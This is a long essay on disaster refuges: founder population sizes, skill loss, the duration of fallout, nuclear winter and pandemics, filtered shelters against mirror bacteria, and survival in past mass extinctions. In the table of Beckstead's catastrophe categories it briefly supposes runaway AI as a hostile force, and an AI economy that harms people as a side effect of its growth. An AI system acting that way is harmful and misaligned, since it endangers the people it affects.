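The ban on inbreeding can only apply to fairly recent ancestors, because everyone in a closed population eventually shares ancestors. If the 450 people had an effective size of 150, they would keep only about 56 per cent of their original genetic variation after 175 generations. Marin and Beluffi say their program leaves out mutation, natural selection and the random loss of variants, and that 98 is a lower limit that might rise once they add these.

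Smith's much higher figure includes an effective population of 23,400 and a margin for at least one severe catastrophe in five generations. Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) gives 10,000 as his minimum for success. The variation formula alone would require far fewer people, since an effective size of 250 would keep 99 per cent of the variation for five generations.

But the formula barely accounts for rare variants, some of which may protect against disease. A variant found in one gene copy in a thousand has an 82 per cent chance of being missing from 100 founders, and almost no chance of being missing from 10,000. A large population is therefore much better for keeping descendants as genetically diverse as people are today, but it is far more than a group needs to survive for 150 years. Project Hyperion, the starship study for which Smith made his estimate, later asked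 designers to plan for only 500 to 1,500 people, as Centauri Dreams notes.

Salotti does not consider genetics in his calculation, which is about whether Mars settlers would have enough time for everything their survival requires, including growing food, making tools, maintaining their air supply and raising children. He subtracts time for sleep, meals and rest, assumes that a quarter of the people cannot work, and estimates that 31.25 per cent of the settlers' total hours remain. That is ten hours a day, every day of the year, for each person who can work, although it includes childcare, cooking and social activities.

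More people help because they can share buildings and machines and specialise. Salotti divides the time that each task takes per person by $n^{\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of settlers and $\alpha$ describes how easily they can share the task. In a simplified version with one value of $\alpha$ for all tasks, if a person alone would need $R$ times the hours available, the minimum is

$$n = R^{1/\alpha}$$

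With $R = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the minimum is 100 people. It falls to 46 if $\alpha$ is 0.6 and rises to 316 if $\alpha$ is 0.4. Nobody has measured these values for a settlement cut off from Earth, and Salotti calls 110 a rough estimate. The 110 is close to Marin and Beluffi's 98 only by coincidence, since the two models have almost nothing in common.

### Founders who succeeded

In a passage that Beckstead quotes, Matheny argued for a 100-person refuge by saying that fewer than 100 founders had populated the Americas and Polynesia. The genetic studies behind this claim do not quite support it. For the Americas, the geneticist Jody Hey estimated in 2005 that the founders had an effective size of fewer than 80, which could mean well over 200 actual people. In 2018, Nelson Fagundes and his colleagues put the effective size at about 250.

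The Polynesian study estimated that 50 to 100 women had settled New Zealand, and a later study estimated closer to 190. With men and children, the first settlers must have numbered in the hundreds. Their descendants increased to perhaps 100,000 by the time James Cook arrived in 1769, about 450 to 500 years later. The settlers had skills suited to island life and found a country full of seals and large flightless birds. Survivors of a nuclear winter would probably find much less to eat.

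The people of Pitcairn Island descend from a far smaller group. In 1790, nine mutineers from the *Bounty* landed there with six Polynesian men, twelve women and a baby. Murder, illness and accidents killed all but one of the men within about ten years, leaving John Adams with ten women and 23 children. Six of the mutineers had fathered children who survived. The population doubled about every 22 years, with the help of a few newcomers, and reached 193 by 1856. The anthropologist Harry Shapiro examined many of the descendants in the 1920s and 1930s and found no obvious harm from inbreeding.

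Pitcairn shows that a few dozen people can multiply quickly despite heavy losses and very uneven numbers of men and women, but not that they usually would. People remember the *Bounty* settlers partly because they survived, while archaeologists know of more than a dozen Polynesian islands whose settlers died out or left. The Pitcairners also traded with passing ships, and within 70 years they had outgrown the island and needed somewhere else to go.

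A much older population crash might be the closest humanity has come to extinction. In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and estimated that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed that low for 117,000 years. According to the variation formula, a population of that effective size would keep about 16 per cent of its original variation over that period, although new mutations would replace some of the loss.

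Other geneticists doubt that the crash happened. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song argued that it was probably a statistical artefact, and that a history without a crash could explain the same data. Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula also found too little evidence for it. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* had earlier inferred a smaller fall at about the same time, from an effective size of 100,000 down to one of 10,000.

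Estimates this far back are uncertain because a population divided into groups that rarely mix can leave genetic patterns resembling a crash. Very old gene variants are also hard to date accurately. This may explain an apparent crash 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago, which *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* describes as a likely artefact. Even if Hu and colleagues are right, 1,280 breeding individuals would mean several thousand people, many more than the 150 in Jebari's proposed refuge. Their result would fit the view that thousands of people can last almost indefinitely, but would be little evidence about whether a hundred could.

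### Keeping skills and technology

A population can survive biologically and still lose much of what its founders knew. In a small group, only one or two people may know how to do a particular job, and they may die before teaching anyone else. Salotti lists the loss of know-how among the risks to a small settlement.

Suppose a group depends on 50 skills, each known to two people, and everyone has a 20 per cent chance of dying without training a successor. Each skill then has a 4 per cent chance of being lost per generation, so the group would lose two skills per generation on average. If four people knew each skill, it would lose one about every twelve generations. A refuge could reach that number by having everyone learn several trades, but 100 people could not cover the thousands of specialised jobs in a modern economy this way.

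The Inughuit, the Inuit of far north-western Greenland, are a well-documented case. They probably numbered fewer than 200 when an epidemic in the early nineteenth century killed many of their older people. The survivors stopped making kayaks, bows and fish spears, although they badly needed them. They relearned these skills only when other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in the 1860s. Books might have helped, but reading how to build a kayak is a poor substitute for years of practice with somebody who knows how.

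Tasmania is a more disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. During their isolation, the Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and eating scaled fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population was too small to maintain its most difficult skills, because learners usually copy imperfectly and a small group has fewer exceptional people to learn from. Critics reply that the Tasmanians may have found better uses for their time, such as hunting seals. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence does not support a general link between population size and complex technology.

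Experiments give Henrich's idea some support. In a computer game that Maxime Derex and colleagues designed, groups of 2 to 16 players learned to make arrowheads and a more complicated fishing net. The larger groups were better at retaining the skill of making the net. But the game was short, and the players didn't need these skills to survive. The Inughuit are better evidence that a few hundred people can lose even essential skills.

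Hanson expects a hundred survivors to start as hunter-gatherers because he doubts that so few people could support even farming. They would return to farming when there were enough of them, and to industry only when the farming population was large and dense.

He is probably too pessimistic about farming. Pitcairn and Tristan da Cunha both had fewer than 100 people for long periods and grew much of their food, though ships brought them tools and other goods. On industry, his case is strong. New Zealand has more than five million people and cannot make any of its ten most widely prescribed drugs for acute treatment. A self-sufficient society with today's technology would therefore probably need tens of millions of people, and perhaps many more. Simpler industry, such as iron tools and water-powered workshops, might take several thousand to several tens of thousands, depending on whether they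 had ore and fuel nearby. (No good experiment or historical count settles either figure.)

Reaching such numbers would take many centuries. If 100 people multiplied as fast as New Zealand's first settlers, by a little over 1 per cent a year, they would need roughly 900 years to become five million. At 0.1 per cent a year, which is still fast for hunter-gatherers over a long period, they would need almost 11,000 years. Nobody alive by then would have used the founders' machines, so the group would have to pass on literacy and basic science for dozens of generations before their descendants could make full use of that knowledge.

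### Numbers for different goals

The ranges below are judgements based on the genetic rules, the models and the real cases. They assume roughly equal numbers of men and women and no continuing threat that kills people faster than births can replace them.

| Goal | Time | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Found a population that can grow quickly on good land | First 100 years | 50–150 |
| Keep a small, closed group healthy | 5–10 generations, or 125–250 years | 150–500 |
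| Keep a population going at a steady size | 40 generations, or about 1,000 years | 1,500–5,000, in several places |
| Preserve the ability to adapt | Many thousands of years | 3,000–10,000 |
| Keep metalworking and simple workshops | Several generations | Several thousand to tens of thousands |
| Keep today's technology without trade | Several generations | Probably tens of millions or more |

The first range is the least certain. Pitcairn had fewer founders than its lower end, and some groups above its upper end would fail through bad luck, quarrels or a poor first harvest. Some forecasters count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain, a much higher threshold than the history of human founders suggests.

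For a stay of about ten years, the occupants' ages matter more than their genetic variation. Jebari's crew of 150 would lose almost no variation in that time. But suppose half of them were women, with ages spread evenly from 18 to 40. After ten years only about 41 of the 75 women would still be under 40, and after twenty years about seven. A refuge meant to last twenty years would therefore have to raise children inside, store food for them and find adults with time to teach them.

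## Which catastrophes can people wait out in a refuge?

People in a well-stocked shelter can easily outlast ordinary nuclear fallout, and people in a sealed group or behind a closed border can probably outlast most pandemics. To get through a nuclear winter, they would need several years' food or an island where crops still grow. But humanity doesn't depend on the refuge if many people outside it also survive, and Beckstead thinks they usually would in a catastrophe that a refuge could survive.

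### How long the hazards last

The durations in the table are rough. Those for catastrophes that block sunlight come mainly from climate models, and the 60 years for cobalt is Jebari's estimate.

| Hazard | Main danger | How long it lasts | What could outlast it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nuclear fallout | Radiation | Days to weeks; months in the worst places | A basement with two weeks' supplies, in most places |
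| Cobalt fallout (hypothetical) | Radiation | About 60 years | No known shelter |
| Nuclear winter, 150 million tonnes of soot | Failed harvests | Roughly 5 to 15 years | Six or seven years' food per person, or a few islands |
| Eruption like Tambora's | Poor harvests | 1 to 3 years | Ordinary grain stocks, if people share them |
| Very large eruption | Failed harvests | Several years, perhaps a decade | Much the same as for nuclear winter |
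| Asteroid winter, worst case | Darkness and cold | Up to 2 years of darkness; a decade or more of cold | A decade of food |
| Pandemic | Infection | 1 to 3 years, or until there is a vaccine | A closed border or a crew already inside |

Fallout fades quickly because most of its early radiation comes from atoms that decay within hours or days. If the dose rate is $R_1$ one hour after the explosion, then after $t$ hours it is about

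$$R(t) = R_1\,t^{-1.2}$$

The dose rate from nuclear fallout drops to about 1 per cent of its level one hour after the explosion within two days, and to 0.1 per cent within two weeks. If the rate at one hour is one sievert an hour, someone who stayed outdoors would receive about 2.4 sieverts by the end of the first day, enough to cause radiation sickness and, without treatment, to kill some people within weeks. After two weeks, a full day outdoors would add about 20 millisieverts, a typical yearly limit for people who work with radiation. Survivors could then go out for supplies, but they should still either spend most of their time under cover or leave the area. Dillon's *Shelter-Evacuation Products* describes planning tools that help American responders compare the dose people would get by staying with the dose they would get on the way out.

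In a nuclear winter, people could breathe the air once the fallout had decayed, but their crops would fail. Smoke from burning cities would rise so high that rain could not wash it out. In 2007 Alan Robock and his colleagues simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. At the rate at which it first cleared in their model, the amount left after $t$ years, in millions of tonnes, would be

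$$M(t) = 150\,e^{-t/4.6}$$

or about 50 after five years and 17 after ten. The soot later cleared somewhat faster than this, but the world was still about 4°C colder than normal after a decade. Joshua Coupe and his colleagues repeated the simulation in 2019 with a more detailed model. The soot cleared sooner, but the first few years were even colder, and much of the Northern Hemisphere froze in summer.

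Researchers disagree most about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos modelled a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the world much. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large gaps in knowledge about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Shulman and Thornley mention such doubts in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, and Shulman thinks a severe nuclear winter is less likely than some forecasters do. Both still expect that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill billions of people.

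Because the cold would ease gradually, survivors would not need to store full rations for the whole period. Suppose they can grow nothing for three years, and then a steadily rising share of their food until they can feed themselves at the end of the tenth year. Each person would need $3 + 7/2 = 6.5$ years' food, or about 1.4 tonnes of rice. A planned bunker could hold that much, but most existing shelters and every submarine on patrol have far less. The occupants could go outside to fish, cut wood and repair their equipment, so instead of a sealed bunker they would mainly need a large food store that nobody took from them.

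Volcanic cooling is usually shorter, because the sulphur droplets that cause it mostly fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two. People survived the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, which was far larger than Tambora's. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs did worse damage. In 2023 Cem Berk Senel and his colleagues estimated that its dust stopped plants from growing for almost two years and took up to 15 years to settle.

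A pandemic does not fade on a predictable schedule. People outside may become immune while the disease continues to circulate, but those who stayed in the refuge will not have been exposed to it. They would need a vaccine, or proof that the disease had died out, before they could safely mix with other survivors.

### Beckstead's three-part bet

Beckstead calls building a refuge a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the occupants will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover when other survivors could not do so alone. The bet pays off only if all three parts come true:

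$$P = P(\text{catastrophe}) \times P(\text{occupants survive}) \times P(\text{others need them})$$

A refuge saves humanity only if a catastrophe happens, the occupants survive it, and their survival is decisive. Shulman and Thornley quote Toby Ord's estimates of a 5 per cent risk of full-scale nuclear war and a 3 per cent risk of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic over a hundred years, which give about an 8 per cent chance of one or the other. If, for illustration, the occupants survived half the time and their survival was decisive in 1 per cent of those cases, the refuge would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of saving humanity. A better-stocked refuge could at most double that chance, by ensuring that the occupants always survived, so the result depends mainly on how often other survivors would need their help.

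To judge this, Beckstead sorted the catastrophes that other writers had proposed into six categories.

| Category | His examples | His view of refuges |
|---|---|---|
| Too much damage | Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-copying nanotechnology, physics disasters, the end of a simulated world | The occupants would die too |
| Too little damage | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Other people could recover without them |
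| Very long-term environmental damage | Climate change, gamma-ray bursts, supernovae | They would not solve the problem |
| Sole survivors | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | A very strong case if it happened, but it probably wouldn't |
| Food crisis | Nuclear winter, very large eruptions, asteroids | They might help |
| Social collapse | Very severe wars or pandemics | They might help |

Runaway AI is in the first category because he pictured it as a hostile force. An AI economy that harmed people only as a side effect of its growth would fit the third category better, because the hazard would have no end date.

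Earthquakes are in the second category because rock breaks before it can store enough strain for one much larger than magnitude 9.6. Chile had an earthquake of about that size in 1960, and it was far from a global catastrophe. Hanson extrapolated from the statistics of smaller earthquakes far beyond this limit.

Gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes of radiation from distant stars, fit the third category less well. A nearby burst would do most of its harm by destroying ozone, and in atmospheric models the ozone largely recovers within about a decade. People in a refuge might be able to wait that long.

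The case for a refuge would be strongest if a catastrophe killed everyone outside it. Beckstead found hardly any catastrophes that might do so. Even all-out nuclear war would leave many people alive at first. A 1979 US government study estimated that 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of people in the Soviet Union would die in the first 30 days. Beckstead considered pandemics and cobalt bombs the only remaining possibilities, and he doubted both. To kill everyone outside a refuge, a pandemic would have to reach all of the more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples.

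He accepts that those peoples might never rebuild an advanced civilisation. The historian Joel Mokyr has argued that industrial science depended on an unusual set of habits in Europe, and might not have appeared anywhere else. If he is right, a refuge full of engineers and scientists would be more valuable than you would expect from its size. But even they could fail to rebuild, and their grandchildren might not value what they knew.

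In a food crisis, a refuge would add almost nothing to the world's food supplies. The world stores roughly 800 million tonnes of grain. At 0.6 kg per person a day, that would feed everyone for about five months, or 1 per cent of humanity for more than forty years if it did not spoil. There would therefore be enough food to save some people, but survivors might share it so widely, or fight over it so destructively, that nobody lasted until the next good harvest. Beckstead thinks a secret, isolated and well-stocked refuge might avoid both dangers. He adds that an armed group that seized a few grain stores and refused to share them might too.

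Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive a social collapse, which would now mean over 800,000 people. They would have most of the world's farms, tools and buildings, and many of them would know how to farm or hunt. Few would be in an organised group that already had food, equipment and varied skills in one place. Beckstead considers this kind of coordination one of the most promising reasons to build a refuge.

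He concluded that other work would probably do more good, such as preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or preparing to produce food without normal sunlight. The foundation that paid for his first study of the question agreed. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) gives two reasons: many shelters, submarines and remote communities already exist, and few threats would kill everybody except people in bunkers.

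### The case for building refuges anyway

Defenders of refuges reply that even a small chance of preventing extinction is worth a good deal of money, but their argument depends on counting people not yet born. Suppose a refuge for 150 people costs 20 billion dollars, ten times Jebari's price for a submarine. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people at about 1.85 per cent per decade. If everyone in the refuge would otherwise die in such a catastrophe, the refuge would save 2.8 lives a decade on average, at more than 7 billion dollars each. American agencies usually judge a safety rule worthwhile if it costs no more than a little over 10 million dollars per life saved.

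Shulman and Thornley accept that refuges would save few people now alive. They argue that governments should still pay for them if citizens are willing to spend money for the sake of future generations. Five dollars a year from each American would raise 1.65 billion dollars, which they say is enough for extensive refuges, though they don't describe a design. They are hopeful that more people could come to care about future generations. In one survey, which didn't ask about paying for refuges, the share of people who thought extinction was uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, rose from 23 to 50 per cent when the questions drew attention to the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when people also imagined a much better future.

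Refuges might also protect against hazards that nobody has thought of. Jebari compares them to the barriers engineers add to a dangerous system because they cannot predict every way it might fail. Beckstead expects unknown catastrophes to resemble the known ones, most of which are too destructive or not destructive enough for a refuge to matter. That is a reasonable starting point, but he considered only one catastrophe at a time, because two independent disasters are very unlikely to coincide. Some disasters would cause others. A nuclear war, for example, could bring famine, epidemics and the loss of medical care together. People who might survive any one of these could die from all three, while a closed group with its own food would avoid much of the danger.

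Secrecy and coordination are stronger reasons, partly because Beckstead takes them seriously. A raiding party might hold a grain store through a long famine, but it would be unlikely to include a doctor, a seed collection and equal numbers of men and women. A planned refuge could have all of these. Adding them to an existing bunker or island would also be much cheaper than building a new refuge, so the sceptics' point about existing shelters is partly a reason to improve those shelters.

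### China and Western Australia during COVID-19

*Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) argues that an ordinary place with millions of people can be a pandemic refuge as long as it keeps the disease from spreading widely, although refuges are usually pictured as small, remote and sealed. The paper distinguishes closed refuges, which allow no contact with the outside, from open ones, which allow some. An open refuge runs a greater risk of infection, but it can keep trading and help people elsewhere.

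Both of their cases were open. The figures cover the start of the pandemic to 18 January 2022, and the estimates come from a disease model and include unreported infections.

| Place | Reported cases per 100,000 people | Estimated infections per 100,000 people | Reported deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 1,358 | 0.39 |
| Western Australia | 49 | No figure | 0.34 |
| New South Wales | 8,011 | No figure | 10.78 |
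| United States | 19,553 | 98,556 | 254.90 |

China is far from isolated. It has 14 neighbours and more than 22,000 km of land border, and the pandemic began there. Its government tested people on a huge scale, quarantined travellers and locked down whole regions. After two people brought the virus across the border from Myanmar, officials tested over 280,000 residents. Outside observers doubted China's death figures, but Baum and Adams think the country clearly had little COVID-19 in those two years.

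Western Australia relied more on distance. A sparsely populated desert separates the state, which has about 2.7 million people, from the rest of the country. The government closed its border with other states in April 2020, and some form of the closure lasted 697 days, according to *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19*. The mines kept exporting iron ore, and for most of that time people inside the state lived fairly normally. Baum and Adams think the two places succeeded because both had strong central control, a shared sense of identity and a strong wish to keep the virus out.

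Both refuges ended when the more infectious Omicron variant arrived. Isolation had given Western Australia time to vaccinate most adults before it reopened in March 2022. China tried to continue, and locked down Shanghai so strictly that residents ran short of food. The government gave up the policy that December, when many older people still lacked booster doses. The virus infected most of the population within weeks, and outside researchers estimate that more than a million people died. A pandemic refuge therefore needs a plan for reopening.

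COVID-19 was too mild to test what would happen if a pandemic threatened civilisation. About 1.9 per cent of people with confirmed infections had died by late 2021, compared with 11 per cent in the SARS outbreak of 2003. Baum and Adams point out that a deadlier disease would give people a stronger reason to keep a border closed, but might also disable the staff who guard it. Trade also continued, as it did on the island nations, so although the two cases are good evidence that governments can close borders quickly, they are weak evidence that a region could then manage alone.

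They also don't resolve Jebari's worry that a disease could spread before anyone notices it, in which case borders would close too late. Early detection could reduce this problem. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) propose searching for unfamiliar genetic material in aircraft waste water at ten large American airports and in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day. They estimate this would cost roughly 260 million dollars a year. If the system worked, many islands and remote regions could close their borders in time to become refuges, at a small fraction of the price of a new bunker.

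### Filtered shelters

Some recent proposals would protect people inside ordinary buildings with filtered air at slightly raised pressure, as in a Swiss shelter. *CBR Threat protection* (2020), American government guidance, calls this a Class 1 safe room. A Class 2 room has filters but little or no extra pressure, so contaminated air can still leak in.

Patel and colleagues consider such rooms, together with fully enclosed suits, for a disease that persists outdoors. Most people would have to stay inside for at least a year, while essential workers went out to run the power stations and the water supply. The researchers think this defence is plausible, but they assume that the government would respond quickly and the public would cooperate. Their main recommendation is to build and test prototypes. Open Philanthropy thought in 2014 that there were better ways to deal with pandemics than more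 shelters, but by 2025 it was one of the donors that funded this research.

*A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a much cheaper design, an inflatable plastic room inside a garage or barn, with several filters in a row. Its author has started a company to sell such shelters. Materials, food and equipment for six people come to $46,400, or about $7,700 per person.

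The filters would have to be extraordinarily good, because the author assumes that a single bacterium could kill everyone inside. Four people would need about 58,000 cubic metres of air a year. If each cubic metre held 10 million bacteria, as in the worst dust storms on record, the filters would face

$$58{,}000 \times 10^7 \approx 6 \times 10^{11}$$

bacteria a year. To keep the chance that even one gets through below 1 per cent, the author wants filters that let through no more than one in $10^{14}$. In Cold War tests at Los Alamos, filters in a row let through one particle in $10^{12}$ on average and one in $10^{10}$ at worst. At those rates, there would be a chance of more than 40 per cent that at least one bacterium got in during the year, and in the worst case about 60 would.

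Extra filters might close the gap, and the air would probably not be that bad all year. Going outside is a harder problem. The best suit the author found cuts exposure by a factor of 50,000, so its wearer would still breathe in more than 150 bacteria an hour in the same air. The shelter would work best for people who never had to leave it, but some people would have to go out to keep the electricity on.

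### Mirror bacteria

These designs are mainly a response to mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody has made them, and many scientists who have studied the risk warn against doing so, because immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria and few natural predators could digest them. *The Four Pillars*, another post on the forum, describes the worst case as a single organism that could kill people, animals and plants and persist in soil or dust.

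Such a catastrophe might never end, because living organisms, unlike fallout or soot, can maintain their numbers for as long as they find food. The shelter's designer doubts that people could stay inside until the danger passed, and sees the shelters as a way to keep them alive while others find a solution. A reader commenting on *Last Line of Defense*, a post about similar shelters, objects that the greatest danger would be to crops and the rest of the living world, which no shelter can protect. The same reader thinks some antibiotics would still cure infected people. Both claims are speculative, since nobody can test how the bacteria would behave outdoors.

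If the bacteria stayed for good, people could leave their shelters only with effective medicines, and with crops that either resisted infection or grew under cover. Patel and colleagues assume that medicines would start to become available a year after the release, but only if the essential workforce was intact. A hundred people in a bunker could not develop or manufacture these medicines, so they would have to live behind filters until the filters wore out, with no prospect of resettling the surface. The same shelters would be far more useful to a country that built millions of them, because its laboratories, factories and power stations might keep running long enough to make going outside safe again.

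## Why did some species live through past mass extinctions?

Species that survived mass extinctions mostly did so because of where and how they already lived. After an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, animals were more likely to survive if they were small, sheltered in burrows or water, and could live on dead matter or seeds. In the much longer crisis that began 252 million years ago, plants and land animals were more likely to survive far from the equator or on high ground. Biologists use the term refugium (plural refugia) for an area or habitat where species persist while conditions elsewhere kill them.

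The end-Cretaceous and end-Permian extinctions were both far worse than anything people have lived through. *History is written by the victors* cites losses of about 68 per cent of all species in the first, which followed an asteroid impact, and about 80 per cent in the second, which most geologists blame on volcanic eruptions in Siberia. The two extinctions are evidence about different kinds of refuge, because the asteroid's effects reached almost the whole planet but the worst passed within years, while the heat after the eruptions lasted for millions of years but was milder near the poles.

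### Heat, darkness and cold after the asteroid

The asteroid was 10 to 15 km across and hit what is now Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. Robertson, McKenna and colleagues (2004), in *Survival in the first hours of the Cenozoic*, argue that most land animals died of heat from the sky within hours. The impact threw rock above the atmosphere, and as the fragments fell back around the world they melted into glowing droplets about 70 km up. For one to several hours the ground received about 10 kilowatts per square metre, roughly seven times as much as from overhead sunlight and similar to the heat of a domestic grill. This would have killed animals in the open even where nothing caught fire. Most of the radiation passed through the air without heating it, so away from the fires the air warmed by only about 10°C and animals under cover could still breathe.

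Robertson and colleagues calculate that 10 cm of soil gave enough protection from the heat. That looks too thin, because the heat conductivity they give for soil is no higher than that of still air. Dry soil conducts heat roughly ten times better than their highest figure. With that conductivity, three hours of heating at 10 kilowatts per square metre would warm the soil 10 cm down by more than 50°C. At 30 cm, the temperature would rise by only about 10°C, and that rise would come most of a day later. Many animals dig deeper than that, so the argument for burrows still holds. Water also gave good protection, because its surface layer absorbed the heat and carried it off as vapour.

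Dust, soot and sulphur then blocked the sun. Robertson and colleagues estimated that the darkness and cold lasted many months, and Cem Berk Senel's team more recently estimated that plants stopped growing for almost two years. Animals that had escaped the heat in burrows now had to find food in the dark while no plants grew.

### The dispute over the heat pulse

The main evidence for worldwide fires is soot. The clay layer from the time of the impact holds an estimated 70 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly soot, which equals about a tenth of the carbon in today's above-ground vegetation. Robertson and colleagues conclude that nearly everything above ground burned. But forest fires today turn at most about 2 per cent of the carbon into soot, and at that rate five times today's vegetation would have had to burn to produce the deposit. Either the forests were much larger, or the fires were unusually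 sooty, or some of the soot came from another source, such as carbon-rich rock at the impact site.

Robertson and three colleagues returned to the question in *Global fires after the asteroid impact probably caused the K-Pg extinction* (2013). They calculated that the impact site could have released only a small part of the soot, and they answered critics who had found too little charcoal for a global fire. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *CU study provides new evidence ancient asteroid caused global firestorm* (2013), the critics had not corrected the charcoal data for changes in how fast sediment built up, and the corrected data show more charcoal than usual.

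A computer model suggests that the heat pulse was weaker. In the model, droplets that had already cooled shielded the ground from the hot ones arriving above them. Science News' *Dinosaurs broiled, not grilled* explains that the ground therefore received less heat for less time. Claire Belcher, whose charcoal research had led her to doubt the fires, welcomed the result. Robertson replied that a weaker pulse could still have lit pine needles and dry leaves, which could have set whole forests alight. The early estimates of what would ignite also relied on tests of prepared timber under steady heat, which is a poor substitute for living plants under a pulse that rises and fades.

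The droplets are good evidence that a pulse happened, but there is weaker evidence that it was deadly everywhere. Few researchers have sampled the layer in South America, Africa or Australia, and Robertson and colleagues accept that distant regions might have escaped the worst. If the pulse was weak or patchy, starvation during the darkness explains more of the deaths. Burrows and water would also have helped animals survive the darkness, because they stayed warmer than the surface and still contained food.

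### Who survived the impact

The table uses the fossil groups that Robertson and colleagues list. The best record of land species comes from western North America, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

| Group | Fate | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dinosaurs other than birds | All died out | Mostly large, with no sign of burrowing or swimming |
| Pterosaurs | All died out | No known way to shelter |
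| Crocodilians in Montana | Five of six species survived | Could stay under water and go long without food |
| Turtles in Montana | About 15 of 19 genera survived | Nearly all lived in water |
| Mammals | Several groups survived, but most North American marsupials died out | Survivors were rat-sized or smaller, and many probably burrowed |
| Birds | Only the modern group survived | Disputed: shelter, diet or luck |

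In 1992 Peter Sheehan and David Fastovsky compared land and freshwater animals in eastern Montana. About 88 per cent of the land species disappeared, but only about 10 per cent of the freshwater ones. Water may have shielded the freshwater animals from the heat. Sheehan and Thor Hansen had proposed another reason in 1986. Food chains in rivers and lakes start largely with dead leaves and other plant remains that wash in from the land, and these would have lasted for some time after plants stopped growing. Freshwater animals had both advantages, so we can't tell from their survival which mattered more.

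Some land animals could live on dead matter too. Burrows in North Dakota, probably made by earthworms, date from less than ten thousand years after the impact. Worms and insects would have fed small mammals and birds. Seeds were another store of food. In 2016 Derek Larson and his colleagues suggested that birds with toothless beaks survived because they could eat seeds, while their toothed relatives needed live prey.

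Seeds and dormant insects could also survive the darkness. In *Tenacious life* (Barras, 2025), the botanist Christopher Cleal says that some plants can survive for decades or even centuries as seeds or spores. Not all seeds last that long, and most acorns sprout or rot within a year or so. No family of ferns, conifers, flowering plants or their relatives seems to have died out at the end of the Cretaceous.

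Robertson and colleagues found exceptions to their rule. A group of diving birds died out even though they could have sheltered in water, while relatives of pheasants survived even though their living descendants neither swim nor burrow. The researchers say that the loss of some small animals doesn't count against their idea, because later effects of the impact could have killed those that escaped the heat. That is reasonable, but it makes the idea hard to test with a list of the species that died out. They offer a better test, which is to look under the fallout on land that was dry at the time. If the heat came first, it should have burned the fallen leaves before the fallout covered them.

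Small body size and shelter explain more about which species survived than distance from the asteroid crater does. *Night lizards survived the Cretaceous–Palaeogene mass extinction near the asteroid impact* examines a family of small lizards that has probably lived around the Gulf of Mexico since before the impact. Many night lizards hide in rock crevices or under bark, and they often bear only one or two young at a time. If their ancestors also had so few young, fast breeding helped species survive but was not essential.

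### Five million years of heat

The Siberian eruptions released enough carbon dioxide to cause extreme warming. Rock weathering and the burial of plant remains would normally have removed the extra gas within about 100,000 years, but the heat lasted about five million years. In *Early Triassic super-greenhouse climate driven by vegetation collapse*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the loss of plants. They mapped plant fossils from before, during and after the crisis, and estimated that plant growth on land fell from 54–63 billion tonnes of carbon a year to 13–20 billion.

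They then put these losses into a model of the climate and carbon cycle. With fewer plants to bury carbon and help break down rock, carbon dioxide stayed high, and surface temperatures at the equator reached 33 to 34°C for about five million years. When they left the losses out, the simulated climate cooled soon after the eruptions stopped.

The damage was worse near the equator. Within 45 degrees of it, 86 per cent of plant species disappeared from the record of leaves, stems and other large fossils. Nearer the poles, the loss was still 66 per cent. In much of the tropics and subtropics, plants between 5 cm and 2 m high replaced forests that may have stood 50 m tall. Fossils of four-limbed land animals are almost absent between 30°N and 40°S, a region that Xu and colleagues call a "dead zone".

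Plants survived in high-latitude regions such as Siberia, and on high ground closer to the equator. They began to spread again after about two million years, and tropical forests returned about three million years after that. The forests eventually looked much as they had before, but they consisted of different species, according to UConn Today's *Plants Struggled for Millions of Years After the World's Worst Climate Catastrophe*.

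Some researchers doubt that so many plants died out. Nowak, Schneebeli-Hermann and Kustatscher (2019), in *No mass extinction for land plants at the Permian–Triassic transition*, argue that the fossil record is strongly biased and that the evidence for a mass extinction of plants is not robust. For instance, conifers and their relatives left far fewer large fossils after the crisis than their pollen would suggest. Critics reply that one tree sheds an enormous amount of pollen, so pollen can hide a large fall in the number of trees. Xu and colleagues add that rivers kept laying down sediment in which plants could have fossilised. Still, some groups certainly survived in places that nobody has identified. Science News' *More plants survived the world's greatest mass extinction than thought* describes fossils from Jordan which show that several groups existed before the crisis, about five million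 years earlier than previously known.

The argument over land animals is similar. Barras quotes Spencer Lucas, who counts fewer than 20 genera of four-limbed land animals lost at the very end of the Permian. Michael Benton replies in the same article that the losses were severe but took about a million years. Whatever share died out, both plants and animals left the hottest lowlands, so the evidence for refugia in cooler regions is stronger than the evidence for any of the extinction percentages.

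### The claimed refugium in Xinjiang

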